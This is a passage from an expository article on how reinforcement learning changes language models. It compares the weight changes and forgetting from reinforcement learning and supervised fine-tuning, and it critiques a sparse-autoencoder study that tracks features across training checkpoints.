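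*The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises Mukherjee and colleagues for counting a weight as unchanged if training moved it by no more than 0.00001, because the spacing between bfloat16 numbers depends on their size. With a measure that takes this into account, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights, but the learning rate may explain part of the difference, since Miahi and Belilovsky note that developers typically use lower rates for reinforcement learning. A fair comparison would keep the learning rate, optimiser, precision and number of steps the same.

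In a finished model that runs in bfloat16, the weights that appear unchanged really are. But training also pushed many of them, though not far enough to cross a rounding threshold, so the pattern of changes doesn't show that training selected a special subnetwork for the new skill.

The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task until reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning did equally well. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept most of their other abilities, while the supervised models lost more. The best predictor of this loss was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. The number of changed weights did not predict it consistently.

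This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so it mainly makes some of its existing answers more likely. In a small experiment with images of digits, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model preserved even more than reinforcement learning did. A researcher who understands the original model may be able to reuse more of that knowledge after reinforcement learning than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But similar outputs don't guarantee similar internal computations, so the researcher would need to check.

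### Following features through training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked inside a model during such training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. If they had trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, entry 500 in one dictionary would have had nothing to do with entry 500 in the next. They therefore trained a single dictionary on activations from all 13 checkpoints, froze it, and measured how the average activation $\bar a_f$ of each entry $f$ changed between the first and the last:

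$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Only about ten of the 12,288 entries changed substantially. In dictionaries for other layers, the largest change grew from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. The entries that became more active responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. Those that became less active responded to things like the objects and units in a problem.

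This is consistent with how the model was rewarded: it received a reward only if its answer was correct and in the required format. As *SAEPO* points out, the reward is usually shared equally among all tokens of an answer, so formatting gets as much credit as reasoning. In one example, the original model correctly calculated the answer, 7, but got no reward because it left out the required marker.

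To test whether the features caused the improvement, the team added the directions of the strengthened features to the activations of the original model:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with the directions added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

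The first column suggests that training more than tripled the model's ability, but the second gives little evidence that the model got better at mathematics, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (20% to 36% for the original model and 23% to 40% for the trained one). Adding the directions had about the same effect as training, and random directions did not produce the same peak. Du and colleagues say in the abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but in these figures it recovers all of it.

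They conclude that short training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. As further evidence, they took 29 problems that a related model got right only after reinforcement learning and let the original version try each one 64 times. It solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. Longer training did more, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate.

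Worked examples in the prompt can also replace some of the training. On the easier of two test sets, they raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% the trained model reached without examples. On the harder set, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%.

Training may work partly by changing how long the model uses a feature. Du and colleagues identified a group of entries that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on the easier set from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing formatting entries made almost no difference. But strengthening the arithmetic entries in the original model added only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from training. These entries stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the original model. An average over a single position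 in the prompt can't show this difference.

### What a fixed dictionary would miss

A fixed dictionary makes checkpoints comparable, but it captures changes only along the directions it contains. Suppose a feature points along $(1, 0)$ in the original model and training rotates it to $(0.8, 0.6)$. A dictionary with only the first direction would show the feature weakening by 20%, even though it is as strong as before. The 0.6 component along the second axis would be left in the reconstruction error.

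That error is large here. Du and colleagues' dictionary leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end. Changes in the unexplained part would not appear in their list of shifted features. The small increase in the error could reflect new structure, but it could also have other causes.

Training the dictionary on all checkpoints means it can include new features, but it is still less likely to learn rare ones. If a feature appears only in the last two of 13 checkpoints and is active on 1% of prompts, it occurs in about 0.15% of the training data, so leaving it out adds little to the training loss. The dictionary also keeps only the 32 strongest entries for each activation vector, so a weak new feature may never be among them.

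The dictionary's training data came from the last token of each prompt, before the model started to answer. A feature for noticing a mistake halfway through a calculation might never be active there. In an agent, the same gap would include everything after the first action, such as recognising that a click has led to the wrong page.

The choice of prompts can also mislead researchers. In one heavily trained run, the model's answers to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give only the final answer in the required format. It still wrote normal-length solutions to new problems. Someone who examined only the training prompts would have concluded that the model had stopped reasoning.

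Du and colleagues announce a benchmark with artificial features, known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but they report no results from it. A simpler check would be to train a second dictionary on the final checkpoint alone and look for entries that have no counterpart in the shared dictionary. Two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint also differ, so this check would need a baseline too.
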